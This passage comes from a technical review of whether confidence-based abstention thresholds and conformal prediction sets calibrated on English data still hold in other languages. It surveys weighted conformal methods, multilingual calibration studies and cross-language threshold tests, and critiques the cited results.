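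With the default λ, uniformly low calibration weights do not make the method more conservative, although Lin and colleagues write that they do and take such weights as a sign of a large shift. If all the weights shrink by the same factor, λ shrinks with them and no mass changes. Only uneven weights make the method more cautious. In the case with 1,000 English examples, each has a weight of 1/99, so λ is also 1/99, every mass is 1/1,001, and the threshold is the ordinary English one. Weighted conformal prediction would have returned every answer here, which is safe but useless. The default λ instead returns normal-looking sets with no protection against the change of language.

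#### The experiments on exam subjects

Lin and colleagues tested the method on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. They used a version with 17 subjects and six options per question, and they calibrated on one subject and tested on another. This gave 272 ordered pairs of subjects for each of 16 open models. The coverage target was 90%, and the embeddings had 384 dimensions.

With standard conformal prediction, every model had pairs of subjects where coverage fell well below 90%, and for several models more than half of the pairs fell short. The weighted method raised median coverage for all 16 models and left fewer pairs far below the target, and the prediction sets grew modestly. The researchers also multiplied the default λ by factors from 0 to 5. Factors below 1 risked low coverage when the subjects differed a lot, and factors above 1 enlarged the sets quickly for little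 gain. Results were similar across three embedding models and three classifiers.

The gains were largest where standard conformal prediction had failed most. Lin and colleagues take this as strong evidence that their method adapts to the shift instead of enlarging every set, but it seems weaker than they suggest, because a uniformly higher threshold would also tend to add the most coverage where coverage was lowest. More correct answers lie beyond the old threshold there. A comparison with standard conformal prediction at the same average set size would be more informative.

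In any case, these experiments are weak evidence about changes of language, because all the shifts were between exam subjects, and questions from different subjects can share much of their vocabulary and style. When a developer moves from English to Swahili, nearly every word may change even if the subject stays the same.

### What an embedding would have to preserve

A better embedding would not by itself make the method work across languages. An ideal multilingual embedding would map a sentence and its translation to the same point, so English and Swahili requests would overlap fully. Suppose a developer has 1,000 English questions and the new requests are their exact Swahili translations. The classifier cannot tell the two groups apart, so every weight is 1 and the threshold does not change. If the correct answer's score is within that threshold for only 70% of the Swahili requests, coverage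 is 70% both before and after the correction.

In this example, the second condition of weighted conformal prediction holds because every Swahili meaning also occurs in English. The first condition may not hold. With the embedding in place of the text, it requires the score of the correct answer to have the same distribution in both languages for a given meaning. This fails if the model is less accurate or less confident in Swahili, because the score depends on the words as well as their meaning. The effective sample size is 1,000, the highest possible value, so this failure can't be detected from it.

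*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes the same problem for a model that answers questions under pressure from its peers. The pressure changes the model's outputs, but the question is the same at calibration and at test, so every weight is 1 and the correction does nothing. Treating the peers' messages as part of the input would turn this into a covariate shift, but the correction would then need a density ratio between pressured and unpressured contexts, which has no meaning in that setting. A developer who includes the language in the input faces a similar obstacle, because English and Swahili requests then do not overlap and the weight of a Swahili request is infinite.

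Real embeddings fall between these extremes, with partial overlap and some loss of information. In *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, Meghrazi and Li (2026) separate the two resulting errors for a method that fixes the size of the prediction set and estimates how often the set misses the correct answer. In large samples, the error of their main estimate is the sum of a term from errors in the estimated density ratio and a term from a change in the miss rate among inputs that share the same representation.

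They propose computing the weights from the model's sorted scores for all the options, ignoring which option has which score. This is promising for languages because English and Swahili requests can have similar sorted scores even though their texts share almost no words. Suppose the model is highly confident on 90% of English requests but only 50% of Swahili ones. High-confidence English examples then get a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and low-confidence ones get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. If the model's top answer is wrong 5% of the time at high confidence and 50% of the time at low confidence, the error rate is 9.5% in English, and the weighted estimate for Swahili is 27.5%.

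That estimate is right if answers given with the same confidence are wrong equally often in both languages. If the model is wrong on 15% of its highly confident answers in Swahili instead of 5%, the true error rate is 32.5% and the estimate is 5 points too low. Meghrazi and Li call this difference the reliability shift and note that estimating it requires either the density ratio of the full inputs or labels from the new population. For Swahili the full ratio is infinite, so labels are required. Weighting by sorted scores can therefore correct for lower confidence in Swahili but not for overconfidence.

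In their experiments on images, the estimates failed badly when the two populations barely overlapped. They calibrated on clean photographs and tested on versions with noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. For one of their two models, a classifier could separate clean from corrupted embeddings almost perfectly (an AUROC of at least 0.95) in 3 of 15 conditions. In those three, the model's top answer was wrong 77% of the time, and the estimated error rate was off by an average of 52 points with embedding weights and 43 points with score weights. In the other 12 conditions, the error rate was 24%, and the estimates were off by 8 and 5 points. A developer whose embedding separates English from Swahili would face the same lack of overlap as in the first three conditions.

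Ordinary weighted conformal prediction also usually exceeded its target miss rate in these tests. With weights estimated from sorted scores and sets averaging at most two labels, it met the target in only 1 of 12 conditions for one model and 4 of 9 for the other, even excluding the nearly separable conditions.

Improving the domain classifier does not reliably help either. On a dataset of bean varieties, Meghrazi and Li made the test data harder and compared estimated weights with the true ones. Calibrating the classifier's probabilities made the weights more accurate on average. But in one setting, where the true error rate was 27%, the estimated error rate went from 8 to 12 points too low. The estimate depends only on the share of the total weight that falls on missed examples, so a classifier can improve on the other examples and still make the estimate worse.

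The certificate in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) includes a penalty for any change in the distribution of answers given inputs, rather than assuming that there is none. The developer cannot estimate the size of that change for Swahili from unlabelled requests, and so would again need labels or a prior belief.

### Tests on real language shifts

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a test of weighted conformal prediction with calibration data in one language and requests in another. Yao and colleagues come close by comparing pooled thresholds, which weight all languages equally, with per-language thresholds, which give zero weight to every language but one. They do not test estimated weights between these two extremes.

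The closest experiment on abstention moves from one English dataset to another. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) compares four ways to calibrate: on source labels alone, on target labels alone, on source labels weighted by an estimated density ratio, and on both sets of labels together. When the source and target were collections of open-ended trivia and search questions, the system answered nothing under any of the four methods, however many target labels it used. Calibration on target labels alone involves no transfer, so its failure points to a problem such as a weak confidence score, low accuracy or too few labels. The paper instead concludes that the two datasets differ too much for a threshold to transfer. When the source and target were multiple-choice benchmarks, calibration on source labels alone again led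 to no answers for two of the models, Qwen and Gemma.

A direct test across languages would be easy to run, because several datasets have the same labelled items in many languages. Researchers could calibrate on English with estimated weights, measure coverage in each of the other languages, and compare it with the coverage of an unweighted threshold that gives sets of the same average size.

### Known languages in unknown proportions

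A service with labelled data in several languages may not know which language the next request will be in, or how the mix will change. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, address this problem for groups in general. They train a classifier that gives each request a probability gₖ of belonging to group k. The threshold for that request is the smallest q for which

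g₁m₁(q)/(n₁ + 1) + … + g_K m_K(q)/(n_K + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

where nₖ is the number of calibration examples in group k and mₖ(q) is the number of those with a score of at most q.

With the 950 English and 50 Swahili examples, the threshold is again the 46th smallest Swahili score if the request is certainly Swahili. If the classifier assigns each language a probability of 50%, a threshold with 912 English scores and 43 Swahili scores at or below it is high enough, since (912/951 + 43/51)/2 is just over 90%. Coverage is then about 96% if the request is English and 84% if it is Swahili.

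Coverage is provably at least 1 − α if the classifier gives the true probabilities. A weaker condition, multicalibration, is also sufficient. It requires that among the requests to which the classifier gives a 70% chance of being Swahili, 70% are Swahili, and likewise for every other value and within every mix of languages the service might encounter. Wang and colleagues also propose a version that averages the classifier's probabilities over a batch of requests and uses one threshold for the whole batch. This version requires only multiaccuracy, which means that the average probabilities match the true proportions in every mix.

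These conditions are strict if the possible mixes include traffic in a single language. When every request is in Swahili, the true proportion of Swahili is 100%, so even the classifier's average can match it only if the classifier assigns Swahili a probability of 100% on every request. A guarantee for Swahili speakers as a group therefore requires perfect language identification, at least on their requests. With mixed traffic, the batch version's guarantee covers only the average over all users.

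Wang and colleagues tested both versions on photographs in 100 random mixes of 26 groups, often dominated by a few groups. For one model and a 90% target, standard conformal prediction averaged 90.5% coverage, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points across mixes. The version with a threshold for each request averaged 91.0% with a deviation of 0.9 points, and the batch version averaged 91.2% with a deviation of 0.6 points, the same as a method given the true mix. When the mixes were more even, the coverage of standard conformal prediction varied by only 1.1 points, so there was less to gain.

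Their experiment with a language model, Llama-3-8B, used a third method, which has no proof of coverage. It needs no group labels and gives more weight to calibration examples whose embeddings are similar to that of the new request. The researchers used it to flag the model's wrong answers in varying mixes of trivia questions and maths problems. The share of wrong answers it caught stayed closer to the target than with standard calibration. Across languages, the method depends on which requests have similar embeddings. If a Swahili request's embedding is close to those of English questions with the same meaning, the method applies English scores to the Swahili request.

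### Language identification and mixed text

All methods that weight by language need to identify the language of each request. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its per-language thresholds, because language identification is less accurate for low-resource languages. Suppose the system misidentifies 20% of Swahili requests as English and applies the English threshold to them. If that threshold gives 70% coverage on Swahili and the Swahili threshold gives 90%, overall coverage for Swahili speakers is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%. Coverage could be even lower if the misidentified requests are also harder for the model.

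Mixed-language text is also a problem for the method of Wang and colleagues, which assumes that each request comes from one of the known groups. The Swahili request in the earlier example, "hey siri saa ngapi", begins with the same two words as the English one. A classifier might reasonably give it a 50% chance of being English, but that doesn't make its score equally likely to come from the English or the Swahili distribution. If a model finds mixed sentences harder than sentences in either language, no weighting of the two sets of scores is sure to give 90% coverage. The same problem arises with a language missing from the calibration data, because the classifier has to divide its probability among the languages it was trained on. A developer can treat mixed text or a new language as a separate group, but that group needs its own labelled examples.

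## Measurements of how well confidence matches accuracy across languages

A confidence threshold set on English data works in another language only if confidence and correctness are related in roughly the same way there. Several studies have measured this relation without offering a guarantee. Most report the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and most find a higher ECE outside English. The size of the increase depends heavily on the model and on how the researchers obtained its confidence.

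### Models fine-tuned on English data

Ahuja et al. (2022) fine-tuned two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, on English data for four classification tasks and tested them in other languages (*On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*). On XNLI, XLM-R's expected calibration error (ECE) was 7.3% in English, 13.3% on average in other languages and 19.1% in Swahili. On a paraphrase test that covers only high-resource languages, its ECE rose from 1.9% in English to 4.3% in the others. For one combination of model and task, mBERT on a causal reasoning test, ECE was almost the same in English (23.4%) and other languages (23.5%).

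On most tasks, XLM-R's expected calibration error was higher for languages that had less text in its training data, differed more from English in grammar, and shared fewer word fragments with English. These properties tend to occur together, and the tests cover at most 15 languages, so the correlations cannot show which properties affect calibration.

Temperature scaling and label smoothing, both using only English data, removed much of the calibration error. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a single number, chosen on held-out examples, before turning them into probabilities. A number above 1 makes the model less confident. Label smoothing trains the model on targets that give the correct label slightly less than full probability and divide the rest among the other labels. Temperature scaling cut XLM-R's average ECE on the non-English XNLI languages from 13.3% to 6.7%,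 and the two methods together cut it to 4.9%. Choosing the temperature on examples in the target language reduced it further, to 4.1%.

However, a shared temperature has little effect when a developer fits the threshold on English data. With two options, it does not change how requests rank by confidence, like the squared probabilities in the earlier example, so the refitted threshold accepts the same requests as before. With more options, the ranking can change somewhat. Temperature scaling matters more when a developer uses a fixed threshold such as Chow's 0.9.

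In *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (2023; journal version 2026), Yang, Dan and colleagues studied how models find answers in a passage, rather than classification. They fine-tuned five models on English questions and tested them on XQuAD, which has the same 1,190 questions in 12 languages. The average ECE was 7.3% in English and about 18% in the other languages, while the share of wrong answers rose from about 33% to 56%.

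Temperature scaling helped here too, and a small mixed-language sample did better than a large English one. For mBERT, the average ECE across the 12 languages fell from 16.4% to 6.3% with 10,600 English examples and to 5.9% with 3,000 examples in seven languages. The difference was larger for mBART, which generates its answers. Its ECE fell from 22.6% to 15.1% with the English examples and to 10.2% with the mixed ones. The mixed sample also improved calibration in languages it did not contain, such as Swahili and Korean.

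Adding translations to the training data had less consistent results. Yang and colleagues took about 9,900 English examples and added their translations into five languages. The average ECE fell from 17.8% to 5.6% for mBERT and from 13.3% to 5.2% for XLM-R. The same amount of additional English data lowered mBERT's ECE only to 12.2%, so the variety of languages mattered as well as the amount of data. But the two generative models hardly improved. mT5's ECE fell from 24.1% to 22.4%, and mBART's from 33.0% to 32.4%. Yang and colleagues conclude that adding cheap translations is an effective way to improve calibration, but their results support this only for the models that select a span of the passage (mBERT and XLM-R).

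Examples in the prompt also had mixed effects. Yang and colleagues gave a chat version of LLaMA2 two solved examples in the question's language, chosen for their similarity to the question. The model's ECE fell from 45.6% to 27.7% in Swahili, but rose from 10.8% to 16.0% in English and from 12.4% to 24.0% in Russian.

### Eight model families and more than 100 languages

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest measurement, which covers open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters from eight families. The models answered questions from MMMLU, a set of exam questions in 15 languages (1,000 questions per language), and Belebele, a reading test in 122 language variants (400 questions per variant). Each question had four options, and the prompt contained eight solved examples in the same language. Confidence was the probability the model assigned to the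 option letter it chose. The table shows the MMMLU results.

| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6% | 23.1% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1% | 26.2% | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Mistral | 23.9% | 34.2% | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Phi | 20.5% | 27.1% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Aya | 20.7% | 26.8% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8% | 21.2% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
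| Qwen3 | 12.1% | 13.7% | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Olmo3 | 28.7% | 27.2% | 0.65 | 0.56 |

Zhou and colleagues emphasise the fivefold increase in ECE for LLaMA3, but that is the most extreme result among the eight models. Outside English, Qwen3's ECE rose by less than two points, and Olmo3's fell slightly. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, fell by 6 to 16 points in every model. Comparing the two Qwen models suggests that training on more languages does not help both measures equally. Qwen2.5 was trained on 29 languages and Qwen3 on 119. The increase in ECE outside English shrank from 5.5 points in Qwen2.5 to 1.6 in Qwen3, but the drop in AUROC went from 8 points to 9.

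Some of the ECE values that Zhou and colleagues report on MMMLU are inconsistent with their other results. ECE can never exceed the square root of the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). For Mistral in Hindi, they report a Brier score of 6.2%, which limits the ECE to 25%, but they report an ECE of 39.8%. Ten entries for Mistral, DeepSeek and Phi exceed the limit set by their Brier scores. LLaMA3's entries do not, but its ECE of 41.9% in Chinese is also too high, because its reported accuracy and average confidence in Chinese allow at most about 36%. The ECE values therefore cannot all follow the paper's definition, and the 23.1% figure is less trustworthy than the AUROC values.

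The Belebele results for LLaMA3 all fall within the limit and show a smaller gap, with an ECE of 4.0% in English and 10.9% on average. ECE was very low in several languages where the model did little better than guessing. In Lao, for example, accuracy was 32.5% and ECE only 2.1%, because the model's confidence was low too. But AUROC was 0.60 in Lao and 0.88 in English, so a confidence threshold would identify few Lao answers worth trusting.

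### Confidence from earlier layers

A language model passes text through a series of layers and computes its output probabilities from the last one. Zhou and colleagues applied the same output step to every earlier layer and recorded the probability each layer gave the model's final answer. In English, expected calibration error (ECE) fell steadily with depth and was lowest at the last layer. In most other languages, it was lowest in the late-intermediate layers, starting at about layer 24 of LLaMA3's 32, and rose towards the end.

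Their explanation is that the intermediate layers represent meaning in a way shared across languages, and that training mostly on English adapts the last layers to English. This fits the pattern, but they did not test it by changing the training.

The Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble (LACE) uses labelled examples in each language to find the layers with a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the last layer. It then averages the probabilities from those layers, without changing the model's answer. On MMMLU, LACE reduced LLaMA3's average ECE from 22.4% to 6.0%, compared with 14.3% for the best single layer across all languages. A final calibration step in each language, which maps confidence to observed accuracy, reduced it to 3.1%.

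The comparison behind that last figure is not quite fair. Zhou and colleagues fitted the final calibration step separately in each language for LACE, but fitted a single one across all languages for the last-layer baseline, which scored 20.2%. Calibrating the baseline separately in each language too would show how much the choice of layers contributes.

For abstention, LACE's effect on AUROC matters more than its effect on ECE, and it depends on the model. LACE raised AUROC on MMMLU from 0.64 to 0.73 for LLaMA3 and from 0.65 to 0.79 for a 70-billion-parameter version. Aya's ECE improved on both MMMLU and Belebele, but its wrong answers did not become easier to find, since its AUROC stayed at 0.68 on MMMLU and fell from 0.73 to 0.70 on Belebele.

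LACE also needs labels in the target language. The main experiments used 1,000 examples per language. With 500, the method selected nearly the same layers (an average overlap of 0.88), but with 100 the overlap was only 0.51. A developer with 500 labelled Swahili examples could already set a conformal threshold. Its set coverage would vary between samples of that size with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Better layers could still raise the answer rate at that threshold.

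Zhou and colleagues found similar patterns when LLaMA3 wrote its answers freely. Averaged over four ways of measuring confidence, ECE on school maths problems was 14.7% in English and 30.1% in seven other languages. For both measures based on token probabilities, an intermediate layer was again better calibrated than the last layer in all seven other languages. In English, an intermediate layer was better on only one of the two measures, and the improvement was small.

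### The effect of instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a model on examples of requests and good responses, mostly in high-resource languages. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined how this changes a model's confidence when it is tested in languages that rarely appear in the tuning data. They tuned Gemma2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on three public datasets, with and without label smoothing, and tested them on two sets of exam questions, one in 29 languages and the other in 42.

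Gemma2-2B showed the largest change. After tuning on the OpenHermes dataset, its average accuracy on the 42-language test rose from 32.6% to 37.2%, but its ECE rose from 5.1% to 31.7%. In Bengali, accuracy rose by 3 points and ECE rose from 6.9% to 37.3%. In Amharic, accuracy rose by only 1 point and ECE rose from 7.1% to 18.7%. Tuning with label smoothing gave an average ECE of 4.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

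The damage extended beyond low-resource languages. In English, the same tuning raised Gemma's ECE from 3.2% to 31.1%, a larger increase than in Amharic. The accuracy gain varied by language and was 7 points in English. On the same dataset, average ECE rose much less for the other two models, from 2.3% to 7.1% for Llama and from 4.1% to 5.3% for Mistral.

Label smoothing was also less reliable than the OpenHermes averages suggest. When the models were tuned on Alpaca instead, smoothing lowered Gemma's average ECE only from 24.2% to 17.0%. Mistral's ECE in Amharic after tuning on Alpaca was 14.4% without smoothing, 20.4% with moderate smoothing and 32.1% with more. Smoothing can thus make calibration worse, and a developer would need labelled data in that language to notice.

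Huang and colleagues do not report how well confidence separates correct from wrong answers, and a rise in ECE alone does not show whether a threshold refitted on English would still work. The threshold would work as well as before if tuning had only stretched all the confidences in the same way, but it would fail if tuning had made the wrong answers in Amharic as confident as the right ones in English.

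### Indonesian regional languages

Confidence can also fall along with accuracy, which leaves ECE unchanged. In *Does System One Transfer?*, Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that chooses from a fixed list of options and returns a probability for each. They used sentences that native speakers had translated from Indonesian into regional languages such as Acehnese, Buginese and Makassarese. One dataset covers sentiment in ten regional languages, and two others cover sentiment and emotion in seven. They preregistered a prediction that ECE would be higher in the regional languages.

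Expected calibration error (ECE) in the other languages was 3.6 points lower than in Indonesian on the ten-language dataset and 2.0 points lower on the other sentiment dataset. On the emotion dataset it was 1.0 point higher, which was not statistically significant. Average confidence minus accuracy changed in the same directions. Accuracy was lower in some languages. In Buginese, giving Jev the original Indonesian sentence instead raised accuracy by 37 points.

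This result may not hold for other models or languages. Fadli and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which Jev's calibration error was three times as high in Russian as in English. They also found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was systematically overconfident on the same Indonesian data, though its accuracy was similar.

Fadli and colleagues also conclude that Jev's confidence ranks its errors less well in the regional languages. Their measure is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the average selective error over all possible answer rates. AURC rose by 0.058, 0.039 and 0.090 in the three datasets, which means that, averaged over answer rates, a larger share of the answers Jev gives in the regional languages is wrong.

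AURC rises when accuracy falls, so a higher AURC in one language does not show that confidence ranks answers worse there. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong in one language and 25% in another, and confidence ranks every correct answer above every wrong one in both. The AURC is then 0.005 in the first language and 0.034 in the second. If confidence is random, the AURC equals the error rate, so it rises from 0.10 to 0.25. Fadli and colleagues make this point when they compare Jev with more accurate models, but not when they compare languages. The evidence that ranking worsens comes mainly from the AUROC results of Zhou and colleagues.

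### What can distort the comparison

Some of the apparent miscalibration probably comes from models that fail to answer with an option letter. A model that guessed among four options would be right about 25% of the time, but Mistral's accuracy on MMMLU was 0.1% in Bengali and 1.6% in Hindi. Zhou and colleagues advise against interpreting calibration where accuracy is at or below chance, yet their averages include such languages. Mistral scored below 25% in seven of the 14 languages other than English. Excluding those seven lowers its average ECE outside English from 34.2% to 25.8%, which removes most of the gap with English (23.9%).

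LLaMA3 shows signs of the same problem. Its average confidence was 23.2% in Chinese and 24.0% in Japanese. If the probabilities of the four option letters added up to one, the largest would always be at least 25%, so some of the probability must have gone to other tokens. Zhou and colleagues also tried two other ways of scoring answers on a smaller sample. The difference in ECE between English and the other languages was 18.5 points with option letters, 6.9 with the likelihood of each option's full text, and 5.5 when the model generated its choice.

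A comparison with results from Huang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They tested the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on translations of the same kind of exam questions, and compared the likelihoods of the candidate answers. In English, the two studies roughly agree. Huang and colleagues found an accuracy of 60% and an ECE of 2.0%, while Zhou and colleagues found 61% and 4.6% with the instruction-tuned version. In Chinese, Huang and colleagues found 49% and 3.6%, while Zhou and colleagues found 23% and 41.9%. Instruction tuning may explain part of this difference, but Zhou and colleagues' below-chance accuracy suggests that the scoring method explains much of it.

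A model's AUROC can be lower in one language because the test is harder for it there. When the model knows fewer answers, a larger share of its correct ones are lucky guesses, which no confidence signal can tell from unlucky ones. Suppose a model is always confident when it knows the answer and otherwise guesses among four options with low confidence. If it knows 60% of the answers in English and 20% in Swahili, its AUROC is 0.93 in English and 0.75 in Swahili. A threshold between the two confidence levels would produce no errors in either language, and the model would answer 60% of the English requests and 20% of the Swahili ones. A lower AUROC can therefore mean a lower answer rate even when the error guarantee holds.

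A mistranslated question can make a correct label wrong, which then looks like overconfidence. Translated sentences may also be easier than ordinary ones because they stay close to the original, as Fadli and colleagues acknowledge for their Indonesian data. Yang and colleagues also used TyDiQA, whose questions come from speakers of each language rather than from translation. On TyDiQA, XLM-R's ECE was 14.1% in English and 14.8% on average, a much smaller gap than on XQuAD. For mBERT the gap persisted, with an ECE of 11.5% in English and 17.3% on average.

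ECE is biased upwards in small samples, because random differences between confidence and accuracy in each bin count as error. A perfectly calibrated model that gave 400 answers, with confidence spread evenly over ten bins, would have an expected ECE of about 5%. Differences of a few points on Belebele, with 400 questions per language, can therefore be noise. The bias is too small to explain the largest gaps. When Zhou and colleagues varied the number of bins from 5 to 25, LLaMA3's ECE on MMMLU stayed between 3% and 6% in English and between 18% and 23% in other languages.

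### Calibration error and thresholds

ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but the two have different effects at an abstention threshold. Suppose a model reports 0.75 confidence on every answer in one language and is right 95% of the time, while in another language it reports 0.95 and is right 75% of the time. The ECE is 20% in both. With a threshold of 0.9, the system abstains on every question in the first language and answers every question in the second, with a selective error of 25%.

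Zhou and colleagues found both underconfidence and overconfidence. LLaMA3 was underconfident on average outside English, with 41% accuracy and 35% average confidence. Aya was overconfident, with 77% average confidence and fewer than half of its answers correct. The two models have similar ECE values outside English in the table, but a fixed confidence threshold would make LLaMA3 abstain too often and Aya answer too often.

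These studies can show that the relation between confidence and correctness changes with the language, and they can suggest causes such as instruction tuning or the mix of training data. None of them tests whether a confidence threshold chosen to meet a stated error limit in one language still meets that limit in another. Even when expected calibration error is stable across languages, the share of questions a model answers can differ, and Yao and colleagues found very unequal answer rates in this situation.

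### Whether calibration collapses

How much calibration worsens outside English varies by model, so "calibration collapse" is too strong as a general description. For the older models fine-tuned on English data, ECE often doubled or more, but scaling with a single temperature removed much of the increase for several of them. Among the newer open models, the change ranged from none to severe, and the most severe results are also the most likely to be affected by problems with answer format. Jev's calibration did not get worse in Indonesian regional languages.

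"Collapse" fits some individual cases, such as Gemma2-2B after tuning on OpenHermes, but that model's calibration collapsed in English too. Confidence separated correct from wrong answers less well outside English in all eight model families that Zhou and colleagues tested, so this effect is more consistent than the rise in ECE. "Decline" describes it better than "collapse", because AUROC outside English usually remained above 0.5, the level expected by chance.

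Most of this evidence comes from models far less capable than the best available in late 2026. Fadli and colleagues included several newer Claude and GPT models, which stated their confidence as a number. On the ten-language dataset, the stronger ones had AURCs of 0.021 to 0.033, compared with 0.066 for Jev. Their higher accuracy explains part of that difference, and Fadli and colleagues did not compare these models' calibration across languages.

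## Tests of English thresholds in other languages

Two studies from late 2026 tested using one threshold for many languages. Šuppa and Kopčan fitted thresholds on English data and applied them unchanged in eleven other languages. Yao and colleagues applied a fixed threshold of 0.9 in 51 languages and also tried a threshold fitted on English. Outside English, the models gave too many wrong answers on one dataset and mostly gave too few answers on the other.

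### Typed decision interfaces

Both studies sent their requests to typed decision interfaces like the one in the opening example. As Brom explains in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), the model computes the probabilities of the options in a single pass, and they sum to one. No probability can therefore fall on text that is not an option. Probability on such text probably distorted several of the earlier confidence measurements.

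The interfaces can also answer yes-or-no questions and place a text on an ordered scale. The first was Jev, which TypeSafe AI's chief executive, Diogo Almeida, announced on September 15, 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*. OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity have since released their own. Šuppa and Kopčan found that such models were trained mostly in English where developers document the training.

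### Two datasets built from English

MASSIVE, the source of the earlier request for the time, contains requests to a voice assistant, each labelled with one of 60 intents. Professional translators localised an existing English collection into 50 other language versions (FitzGerald, Hench and colleagues, 2022).

*XNLI* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018) collected 7,500 English sentence pairs, each labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Translators put the pairs into 14 other languages, including Swahili and Urdu. They translated the two sentences of each pair separately, so the label copied from English can be wrong. In one pair, "upright" followed from "standing" in English, but the Chinese translation of "upright" meant "sitting upright", which contradicts "standing".

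To check how often translation changes the relation between two sentences, two bilingual annotators relabelled 100 English and 100 French sentence pairs. Their labels matched the official ones 85% of the time in English and 83% in French. Conneau and colleagues conclude that translation preserved the relation. However, with samples this small, the true difference in agreement could be as large as 12 points, and French was the only translated language checked.

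### Thresholds fitted on English decisions

Šuppa and Kopčan took 500 English decisions from each dataset. They used 250 to fit a temperature for each model and the other 250 to set two thresholds, one that kept the observed selective error at or below 5% and a conformal one with α = 0.1. They applied both thresholds to 500 items per dataset in each of twelve languages, keeping the instructions and options in English.

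The table shows the selective error under the 5% threshold, with the answer rate in brackets. "More web text" is the average for German, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese, each of which makes up at least 4.2% of the pages in a large web crawl. "Less web text" is the average for Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu, each of which makes up at most 0.36%.

| Model | XNLI, English | XNLI, more web text | XNLI, less web text | MASSIVE, English | MASSIVE, more web text | MASSIVE, less web text |
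|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 3.5% (63%) | 9.8% (55%) | 9.9% (37%) | 3.0% (47%) | 2.9% (39%) | 2.2% (29%) |
| pplx-decider (Perplexity) | 4.5% (93%) | 10.4% (89%) | 13.3% (82%) | 1.7% (59%) | 1.9% (54%) | 2.3% (43%) |
| d1 (Liquid AI) | 4.7% (89%) | 10.0% (81%) | 12.7% (67%) | 4.1% (68%) | 5.0% (64%) | 6.0% (50%) |
| Mercury (Inception) | 4.9% (85%) | 9.6% (74%) | 10.5% (58%) | 4.0% (60%) | 3.4% (57%) | 4.4% (46%) |
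| Kev-4B | 5.1% (78%) | 12.6% (72%) | 22.4% (52%) | 6.6% (49%) | 8.0% (43%) | 11.3% (23%) |
| Decision-1 (Microsoft) | 2.3% (70%) | 11.0% (64%) | 17.4% (41%) | 3.7% (81%) | 4.5% (78%) | 5.2% (62%) |

#### XNLI

On XNLI, all six models stayed close to the 5% target error rate in English but exceeded it on average in other languages. The error rate was 7.8% to 12.4% even in German and French, so the problem is not confined to low-resource languages. The answer rate also fell, so abstaining more often did not protect users from errors. Two other models could not be assessed because the threshold accepted no English requests for gpt-6-luna and only 3% for Solar, a model from Upstage.

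A guarantee on joint error would have held up better for some models. Multiplying the averages in the table gives Jev a joint error of about 2% in English, 5% in the languages with more web text and 4% in those with less. For pplx-decider, which answered most requests in every language, joint error rose from about 4% in English to 9% and 11% in those two groups.

The conformal sets also lost coverage. For these six models, set coverage on XNLI was 90% to 92% in English, 80% to 83% in the languages with more web text and 65% to 76% in those with less. The sets were hardly larger in the other languages, and those of pplx-decider shrank from an average of 0.96 labels in English to 0.90 in the languages with less web text, where their coverage was 75%. With an average of 0.90, at least 10% of the sets must be empty, so empty sets account for at least 10 of the 25 percentage points of missed coverage.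 That leaves at most 15 wrong answers for every 90 one-label sets. Under the one-label rule, the selective error could be as high as 17%, compared with a limit of about 5% from the same calculation for English.

Šuppa and Kopčan repeated the XNLI test on new items that shared no source sentence or near-duplicate text with the earlier ones. They fixed the set of items before sending any to a model but did not preregister this analysis. The same thresholds gave selective errors of 1.3% to 3.6% in English and 8.4% to 13.2% in German and French. Set coverage in the languages with less web text was 65% to 75%. The failure on XNLI was therefore not due to chance in the first sample.

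#### MASSIVE

On MASSIVE, most models stayed near the error target by answering less often. Jev answered 46.8% of the English requests but only 10.8% of the Swahili ones. Kev-4B and d1 were exceptions, with Swahili error rates of 14.9% and 10.6%. The conformal sets fell short of their coverage target here too, averaging 80% to 90% in the languages with less web text.

Some models were also below the 5% error target in English. A threshold fitted to that target on a sample of 250 will often be stricter or looser than intended. The threshold for pplx-decider gave an error of only 1.7% on the English test items, so its error could have doubled in another language without exceeding the target.

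Brom reports a less favourable result for Jev. With a threshold calibrated on English MASSIVE requests, Jev met a guarantee of 95% accuracy among its answers in only 8 of 51 other locales. The two studies probably disagree less than they seem to. Brom judges each locale by how often the threshold fails to give 95% accuracy, so an error rate slightly above 5% can count as a failure. Šuppa and Kopčan instead measure the size of the error for a single threshold. Brom also tested many more languages.

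The English instructions may have made these gaps look smaller than they would be in a fully localised product. When Šuppa and Kopčan used Claude Opus 5.5 to translate the instructions and options, the quality of the models' probabilities on XNLI fell, mainly in the languages with less web text. They did not retest the thresholds with the translated instructions.

### A fixed threshold of 0.9 in 51 languages

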